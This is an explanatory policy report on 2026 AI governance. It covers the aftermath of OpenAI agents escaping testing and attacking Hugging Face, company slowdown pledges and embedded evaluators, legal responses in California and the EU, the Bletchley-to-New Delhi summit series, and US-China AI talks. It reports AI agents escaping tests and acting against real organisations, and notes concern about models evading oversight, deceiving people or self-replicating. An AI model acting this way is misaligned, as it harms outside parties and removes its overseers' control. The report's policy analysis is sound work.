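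Nobody was hurt this time and the economic damage was minimal, as Amodei later acknowledged. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers at METR and Redwood thought better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute also disclosed that agents had escaped from tests, and a later disclosure concerned Australia's Medicare statistics service.

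### Warnings from inside the companies

Anthropic had raised the idea of a slowdown before the attack. In early June it wrote that the world would benefit from having a way to slow or temporarily stop AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In a passage quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way others could verify. It added that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. No system for verifying this existed, so the promise did not yet require Anthropic to do anything.

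On 28 July a much larger group, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. Some signatories wanted more than tools. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that improves itself to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Another OpenAI researcher, Alex Zhao, feared that governments afraid of falling behind would tolerate catastrophic risks. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which quotes them both, also describes obstacles to a slowdown, including what it calls the most expensive infrastructure bet in history.

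Two former Anthropic employees issued public warnings in September. Jacob Coxon, who had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). On 11 September Joe Benton, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, publicly explained why he too had left, writing that humanity "may not survive this transition". He wrote that many safety researchers feel trapped because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but less conscientious people will replace them if they stop.

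ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic put the chance that AI will "kill all humans" within the next decade at 10%. Most of the security professionals in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey had put the chance of extinction over 50 years below 1%. The researcher's estimate is more than ten times as high, for a period one-fifth as long. Someone who works with unreleased models may know things that a retired diplomat does not, but their estimate may also reflect years spent among people who share the same fear.

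### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. Second, the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He thought that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

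News reports called the essay a slowdown, and it does argue for one, but the only thing Anthropic committed to do alone was to let outsiders watch. Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess training as well as finished models.
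2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic took on the first step unconditionally and asked governments to require it of other frontier developers. The second step depends on the US government, because American competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. Amodei suggested the government could issue waivers, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

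Altman quickly committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators as well and promised more detail. ABC News reported that he also scaled back the company's AI development that month, writing, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." To check whether OpenAI has kept to that principle, an outsider would need to know which training runs the company delayed and for how long.

Anthropic gave figures of that kind at the end of November. It had delayed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a newly trained frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable.

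| Commitment | Condition | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June: slow or pause development | Other frontier developers verifiably do the same | Nobody yet, since the systems for it do not exist |
| Anthropic, September: embedded evaluators | None | The evaluators, who publish their findings |
| OpenAI, September: embedded evaluators | Altman promised details later | The evaluators |
| Anthropic, November: start the next model at least six weeks late | More delay if safety work falls short by January | Anthropic judges whether it is ready |
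| Anthropic, November: 14-day wait after training each frontier model | Experimental, and may get longer | Embedded evaluators, if they can see how staff use the model |

### How much would 14 days help?

Amodei thinks the law should require more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for American legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He suggests an initial waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified government agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic's own wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one its chief executive recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to the pressure on AI companies to balance safety with what investors want.

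The wait would delay the next model by less than 14 days, because Anthropic's researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose, hypothetically, that the old model lets them work at 1.8 times their unaided speed and the new one at 2 times. In 14 days with the old model, they would do what takes 12.6 days with the new one, so the wait would delay them by 1.4 days. A 90-day wait would delay them by nine days. But if the new model raised their speed from two to six times the unaided rate, a 14-day wait would delay them by more than nine days and a 90-day wait by 60. A waiting period therefore slows development only a little while progress is steady, but much more when one model is far better than the last, which is the case Amodei fears. It would also give staff and evaluators time to examine a model before it influences its successor.

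The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer of 14-day waits hopelessly small. He assumes, generously, that all work stops during each wait and that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six waits would give humanity 84 more days. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, without waiting for competitors.

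Amodei does not accept that Anthropic is on such a course. He believes careful developers can make the risks very small, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He also fears that a halt would let authoritarian states build AI first. A longer waiting period would not settle the two men's disagreement about how dangerous the next few models are.

The six-week delay is the larger concession, since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but a company that could find so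 many in a few weeks probably did need the time.

### Who checks the companies?

By 15 October Anthropic had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and was working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that it was in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to know nearly as much about its systems as it does. They can then publish conclusions based on material the company considers too sensitive to release.

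The first major results were useful, but outsiders must take much of them on trust. According to The Straits Times, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That is direct evidence about the process Amodei wants to limit. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers, which is a fair reason. METR also warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot judge whether METR chose the right one without seeing that evidence.

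*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is weakest on authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Amodei has asked for a law that includes embedded evaluators, which could prevent Anthropic from revoking their authority.

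### The response in Washington

Members of Congress were slow to take an interest in the Hugging Face attack. After visiting Congress at the end of July, Altman told reporters that the attack had not really come up, according to notes reproduced in Mowshowitz's blog post *AI #179 Part 2*. Altman said OpenAI had permanently deactivated the model responsible. He was open to mandatory testing before release, though he said the "right version matters a lot", and he thought independent federal auditing made sense.

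Six weeks later, Congress was paying more attention. At a panel in Washington on 11 September, Hendrix (2026), in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, read out a headline about Senator Josh Hawley pressing OpenAI about the attack and another from the Wall Street Journal that said "Congress is suddenly waking up to the AI doomsday threat". Hendrix also described legislators rushing out bills, some of them in response to the news. METR's report and the resignations had both come during those six weeks, and it is hard to say which mattered more. The Senate held its "Rogue AI" hearing on 30 September.

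President Trump was less receptive and played down the need to slow the technology, telling reporters in Ireland in September, "Whoever wins with AI wins." That month, his administration and AI companies produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is compatible with Trump's position because inspection need not slow companies down much. It adopted the part of Amodei's plan that companies had already offered to carry out, but did not write inspection or any limit on the speed of AI development into federal law.

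Government policy still changed. Trump's executive order in June had set up voluntary assessments of cyber capabilities. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing that also covered biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. By the autumn the White House accepted that outsiders should examine the companies, though it let the companies choose the examiners. It also agreed with China on a channel for warnings about AI incidents, and gave the Director of National Intelligence a part in deciding who would write the industry's safety rules.

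Congress had not passed a federal law on frontier AI safety by the end of November. States have led AI regulation so far, Lotz notes, and legislators in Washington were still arguing about whether a federal law should override state ones. She also reports that calls for new restrictions were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. Legislators may yet do more than they did in 2026, and the unsigned framework that circulated in November is one example of what they could do.

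Security bodies mostly did assessment work in these months. MI5 set up a centre to judge AI threats, and Britain's AI Security Institute tightened its testing environment after its agents acted against real organisations. These steps may lead to better warnings, but neither requires developers to do anything. No defence ministry announced that it would treat an attack by a company's AI agents like an attack by a foreign state.

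### California and the European Union

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Whether the attack was foreseeable could decide the case, so a judge or jury may want to know what OpenAI's staff had learned by early July and what they did about it. METR's report mentions earlier incidents during training and activity in late June that preceded the attack, but METR did not investigate how OpenAI had responded to them. Lawyers in an American civil case can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, which METR could not do.

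The suit is a slow and indirect way to make safety policy. Any compensation might be small because the attack did little economic damage. The court would also judge only one company's past conduct, while a regulator could set rules for all developers. But a ruling that developers must foresee this kind of escape would affect how every American AI company runs its tests.

The European Commission has broader powers. Since 2 August it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European legislators had set that date two years earlier, so the powers themselves were not a response to the summer's events, but the Commission's use of them would be. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to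 Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The companies may have a defence, since some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the AI Act. If they are right, the law would cover a model once a company sells it but not while the company is testing whether it is dangerous, which is when the agents escaped. The Hugging Face attack also took place three weeks before the Commission's powers began. Even a failed investigation would show legislators which gap they had to close.

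### The dispute over motive

Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic's and OpenAI's warnings appeared to be attempts to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety rules (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, PBS News, 2026). Others had doubted Anthropic's sincerity since June. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said of the company's first proposal, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down", and expected Amodei to carry on at full speed.

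Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more careful case. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that Anthropic was ahead when it called for a slowdown, and that it was preparing to go public while telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. If every company slows down together, the leader benefits because it keeps its lead. For Karpf, Amodei's sincerity matters less than whether the industry should police itself at all.

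The companies answer that they have asked governments to regulate them. OpenAI wrote in June that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately decide the rules. Amodei says Anthropic has argued for regulation for years, despite accusations of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

Amodei's November proposals are better evidence than either side's account of his character. Some would help Anthropic commercially. He supports three bills on the export of advanced chips, which would hold back Chinese competitors, and waivers from competition law would let the leading developers make agreements that might also protect their position. Other proposals would constrain Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that obeying a new AI law should not shield a company from lawsuits. He also wants states to be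 able to go further than Congress in most areas, and would let an agency extend the waiting period well beyond 90 days. A company that only wanted to write its own rules would be unlikely to ask for all of these.

Mowshowitz supports Amodei on liability and on the states, but still considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. His position shows why governments can't reliably tell from a company's sincerity or self-interest whether the rules it proposes are too weak or worth having. Officials would have to judge for themselves whether a wait should last 14 days or 90, and which version of mandatory testing is right.

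## What did the AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi achieve?

Britain called the first international AI summit, held at Bletchley in November 2023, partly so that governments could start answering such questions together. Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union warned that frontier AI might do catastrophic harm. The New Delhi declaration has about three times as many signatories and does not contain the word "risk".

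The summit declarations are not binding. The summits achieved more through their by-products: an international scientific report, a network of testing institutes, and a promise by AI companies to publish plans for managing severe risks. California and the European Union have since made such plans part of their law.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak's government wanted the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The United States and China both signed the summit's declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined a year later.

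The Bletchley Declaration warned of the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It recognised both main causes of danger, stating that harm might come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It did not mention extinction, although the heads of the leading AI companies had done so five months earlier.

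The governments' commitments to address the risks were much weaker, and did not require any of them to change domestic policy. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, which each country could classify according to its own circumstances. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but did not require tests before a model's release.

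The summit had two lasting results. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute there, and the participating governments backed a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, as a minister told the UK Parliament. Four leading developers also agreed to let testers examine their models before release, but three had still not given the British institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

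### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit and set safety, innovation and inclusivity as its aims. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects the texts agreed there. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration that refers only to a "broad range of risks". The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement that is more specific about loss of control than any other declaration in the series.

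The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's capability or propensity to "evade human oversight", including by getting around its safeguards, deceiving or manipulating people, or copying itself without permission. By using the word "propensity", they acknowledged that a model might tend to do these things without anyone telling it to. They also named the risk of models helping with chemical and biological weapons.

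China did not sign in Seoul but did not rule out returning, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation. The more specific wording seems to have deterred few other countries. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, were also missing from the ministers' list in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand were new.

The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as a first step towards global standards. Agreed thresholds would have met a need that American security professionals still complained about in 2026. But the French summit's statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan.

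Even the ministers' statement had a gap. It described their role in managing frontier risks in terms of "commercially or publicly available" models, which does not clearly cover models that a company uses only internally or that an army builds for itself.

The summit's most important product was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed and four more had joined by early 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main promises. Companies would assess their models' risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

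Companies promised to give up a model if it crossed risk thresholds, which was more drastic than anything a government promised at the four summits. But each company could choose its own thresholds and decide whether a model had crossed them, and it faced no penalty for breaking its promise.

### Paris, February 2025

By the time of the Seoul meeting, France had named its event the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted it with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted to promote an optimistic view of AI. The University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the summit's main themes as innovation, investment, environmental sustainability and access for everyone, and puts attendance at more than 1,000.

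The statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, follows those themes, covering jobs, energy, market concentration and the gap between rich and poor countries. Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the companies' commitments. The only AI risks they specifically promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", such as disinformation. The summit's main product was a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, to share data, computing power and training.

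The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories, while the Law Gazette, a magazine for British solicitors, counted 60 national governments. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused.

Baroness Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, gave Britain's reasons in a letter after taking a question on the subject in the House of Lords. The government agreed with much of the statement and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. But it thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". The German broadcaster DW reported that a spokesman for the prime minister had given much the same explanation at the time.

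The American government gave no formal reason for not signing the leaders' declaration, according to the Law Gazette. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) relayed reports that American officials disliked references to "sustainable and inclusive AI". Vice President JD Vance's speech, transcribed in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), is better evidence of what the administration thought. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and that restricting AI would unfairly help established companies.

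DW reported that Vance left after speaking, so he missed Macron's closing address. Macron also promised less red tape, but argued that AI would not be trustworthy without some regulation. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, welcomed Vance's speech as a rejection of European caution.

The two governments therefore seem to have refused to sign for opposite reasons. The United States probably found the text too close to regulation, while Britain found it too weak on security. Britain's explanation is open to doubt because an important ally also refused, and Britain had reason to please that ally's new president. The explanation was consistent, however, and fits the decision to rename the British institute around security that same month. It is harder to reconcile with Britain's decision a year later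 to sign the New Delhi declaration, which covers the dangers of AI even less.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India's five-day AI Impact Summit was the first in the series held in the Global South. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that the summit attracted $200 billion in investment. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed more than $250 billion for infrastructure alone, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). These were pledges, so the amount investors actually spend may be quite different.

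The Indian government wanted to spread the benefits of AI. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, begins with a principle translated as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". Its sections cover access to computing power, economic growth, science, skills and energy, with a short passage on secure and trusted AI.

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, while "risk", "harm" and "safety" never appear. The signatories came closest to discussing danger when they agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognised a Trusted AI Commons, an optional collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country could use. It might help with loss of control if institutes contribute tests for deception or self-replication, but the declaration includes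 no request for such tests.

The list of signatories is far more impressive. It had reached 91 countries and organisations by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The United States, China and Britain all signed, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran.

The wording helps to explain why the American government signed this time. The governments promised to respect national sovereignty, endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures", and left out the terms "sustainable" and "inclusive". The American administration had warned against regulation in Paris, and it had very little to object to in this text.

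### How the wording changed

| Text | Catastrophic harm | Loss of control | Testing before release | Security agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes, as "issues of control" | Safety testing, with no timing given | No |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | No | No | No, though it notes the companies' commitments | No |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | "Severe risks", including chemical and biological weapons | Yes, in detail | External evaluations, with no timing given | No |
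| Paris statement, 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | No | No | No | No |

The last column is the same for every summit. Even at Bletchley, where governments were worried about cyberattacks and biotechnology, they gave no task to their intelligence agencies or armed forces. The summits are mostly the responsibility of science, technology and economic ministries. Switzerland will host the next one, and its department for the environment, transport, energy and communications is leading the preparations.

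The fading language in the summit declarations does not reliably show what individual governments did. Britain signed the New Delhi text, but its institute kept testing for loss of control. The EU included loss of control in its Code of Practice five months after the Paris statement omitted it.

### Did the companies keep their Seoul promises?

The companies that signed in Seoul promised to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original 16 had not fully kept that promise by then, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI. Meta had published a framework a week before the summit, while xAI had only a draft, which it finalised that August.

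By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI from China, Inflection AI from the United States, Mistral from France, and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. IBM had summarised its existing rules without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

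Sixty percent is a poor result for a promise that only required companies to publish a document. But the frameworks cover more of the frontier than that figure suggests, because the 12 companies that published them include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Coverage is weakest in China, where no signatory had published a framework and some of the best-known developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had never signed.

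*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, scored the quality of all 12 documents against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could have improved a great deal by adopting practices that other companies already used.

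Loss of control, which ministers in Seoul had described carefully, was among the companies' weakest areas. Stelling and colleagues called their measures against it "vastly underdeveloped", because the companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity, although setting a threshold for intolerable risk was a central part of their promise.

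Many of the frameworks also leave the company room to avoid its commitments. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" qualify important decisions, including whether to pause development. Several companies judge risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowers its standards, the others may feel free to do the same. Some had weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

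These scores measure only what a company has written down, so a careful company with a short document may score lower than a careless one with a long document. Stelling and colleagues accept that scoring involves judgement, and that low marks may be natural in a field far younger than aviation. The companies did better on some basic matters, such as setting out how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, where ten of the 12 scored at least 50%.

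Outsiders also need to know whether companies follow their own frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argued that this often remained unclear and proposed that independent reviewers check. G42, an Emirati company, has promised yearly external audits. Anthropic's framework provided for a review about once a year, but it covered only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether they worked. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were more demanding because they also examined the reasoning in the reports.

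Legislators have since given the frameworks some legal force. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office a framework, and California can fine large developers for breaking theirs. These rules go further than the governments in Seoul asked, and they move part of a voluntary promise to step five of the scale of priority. They also give companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is hard to break. Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation in California.

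### The scientific report and the institutes

The report that governments backed at Bletchley became the *International AI Safety Report*. An interim version appeared in time for Seoul, the first full edition shortly before Paris, and the second shortly before New Delhi. Bengio's team also published two short updates in late 2025 because the science was moving too quickly for a yearly report. Few governments could produce such an assessment themselves, so for many the report is the most thorough one available.

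In the latest edition, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems were not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control. Five months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. People could still shut the agents down, so the attack is consistent with that judgment, but it suggests that AI systems were closer to that capability than many readers would have assumed in February.

Diplomats have made less use of the report over time. Ministers in Seoul welcomed the interim version and looked forward to the final one, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration refers to it. A government could have attended either summit without being asked to respond to the findings.

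The network of institutes began with the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to. The leaders wanted their institutes to share information about what models can do, monitor safety incidents, and build tests together. Members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. They have since run joint exercises, first in different languages and later on tasks for AI agents, in which several institutes test the same model and compare results.

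This work is useful because small differences in method can change a result. A team that gives a model more attempts or better tools than another team may conclude that the model is more dangerous. If the institutes agree on a method, a small country can rely on tests from London or Singapore and spend its money on something else. The network's current name, which refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety, describes this job fairly well.

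The network has no power over developers, and China is not a member. Its founding statement concerns commercially and publicly available systems, so its remit at best barely covers models that companies keep for internal use. Its founders had hoped it would help monitor incidents, but the main disclosures in summer 2026 came from individual companies, METR and Britain's institute.

### Why did the series move away from safety?

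The harsher reading is that the summits lost their purpose. In 2023 governments called it "especially urgent" to understand and address the risks of frontier AI. Since then the models have become far more capable, while the declarations have shifted to other subjects. Ministers hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready for Paris, but the statement from that summit does not mention them. On this view, the later summits are mainly trade fairs attended by heads of state, and may do some harm by making governments appear to be acting.

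A more favourable reading is that the summits had to widen their agenda to attract more countries. Most of the 91 signatories in New Delhi have no frontier developer. Their governments had little reason to attend a meeting about testing other countries' models, but good reason to attend one about computing power, skills and investment. These countries may matter a great deal later, because if a few countries agreed to limit the training of very powerful models, a developer could move its data centres to a country outside the agreement.

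The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent for this kind of bargain. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, and in return the treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. The New Delhi declaration similarly offers help with AI, but it does not call for restraint or inspections in return. Supporters of this reading therefore have to hope that later summits will add those obligations.

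It is hard to blame new members for the missing warnings, because 26 of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley also signed in New Delhi (all but Nigeria and Türkiye). These 26 governments, including those of China and the United States, had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley. They could have repeated it in a separate text for those willing to sign, as they did in Seoul, where leaders and ministers agreed different documents on successive days.

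Two other causes probably mattered more. First, each host chose its own subject, and France had settled on "action" months before Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Second, the United States, which has the most frontier developers, then got a government that regarded talk of AI safety as a threat to growth. Any host who wanted an American signature after February 2025 had a strong reason to avoid AI safety.

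The case for a broad summit agenda has also weakened. In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Countries that mainly want access to AI now have a larger forum where they can ask for it, so the summit series could return to frontier risks without excluding them.

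### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at Geneva's Palexpo exhibition centre on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to help shape the programme. The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute, but the Swiss Federal Council promises in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that their money will not influence the agenda.

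The Swiss have set two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The second at least brings back the word "safe", but a summit about safe use could overlook testing, which is when the agents escaped in summer 2026, before any customer had used them. The Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for about 40 countries at the UN dialogue in July, and the threats he named were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions.

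The agenda could still change. The Swiss government says it has left room in the framework for new developments, and governments, companies and researchers can take part in preparatory events called the Road to Geneva. A government that wanted to revive the Seoul ministers' work on thresholds could propose it there.

The summits are also getting further apart. Seoul came about six months after Bletchley, Paris nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. Geneva will follow 16 months after New Delhi. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of task AI agents can complete alone was doubling every seven months. If that pace continues, the length will grow almost fivefold between New Delhi and Geneva. At the faster pace that Britain's institute has measured for hacking tasks, doubling in under five months, it would grow more than ninefold.

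The United Arab Emirates will host the summit after that, in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026). Two Emirati organizations signed the Seoul commitments. G42 scored higher than any other signatory on external audits, while the Technology Innovation Institute had published no framework by December 2025.

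## What did the leaders' meetings of 2026 reveal?

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement between those two governments could matter more than a declaration with 91 signatories. An earlier attempt began in November 2023, when President Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and approved talks on AI risk. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, with officials from the National Security Council and the State Department leading the American side and a foreign ministry official leading the Chinese one. According to four participants cited in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic. Only four months later, standards officials in Beijing published a framework that raised the same danger, so the delegates may not have spoken for their whole government. In November 2024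 the two presidents agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting.

The official talks then lapsed for 28 months. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

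### Beijing in May

Donald Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The visit produced few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). The conservative American think tank judged that strategic competition had not changed, and expected later meetings to manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts.

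The two governments also adopted a new phrase for their relationship, "constructive strategic stability". Cold War arms controllers used "strategic stability" to mean that neither side had a reason to strike first. One contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026), a DigiChina forum of China specialists, thought the new tone would last only as long as the Trump administration stayed pragmatic.

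Officials needed four months to arrange the first AI talks. Over the summer, Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms such as the definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. That aim was modest but useful. California and the European Union use thresholds that differ by a factor of ten, and a warning about a frontier model is less helpful if the United States and China disagree about which models count. The wording on AI that the American and Chinese governments published in September does not define a frontier model.

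### The September talks

On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice premier in charge of China's economic policy. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue, which is accurate only if the Geneva talks are excluded. Reuters had expected the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted entirely to AI (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Instead, officials discussed AI during broader consultations on the economy and trade, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

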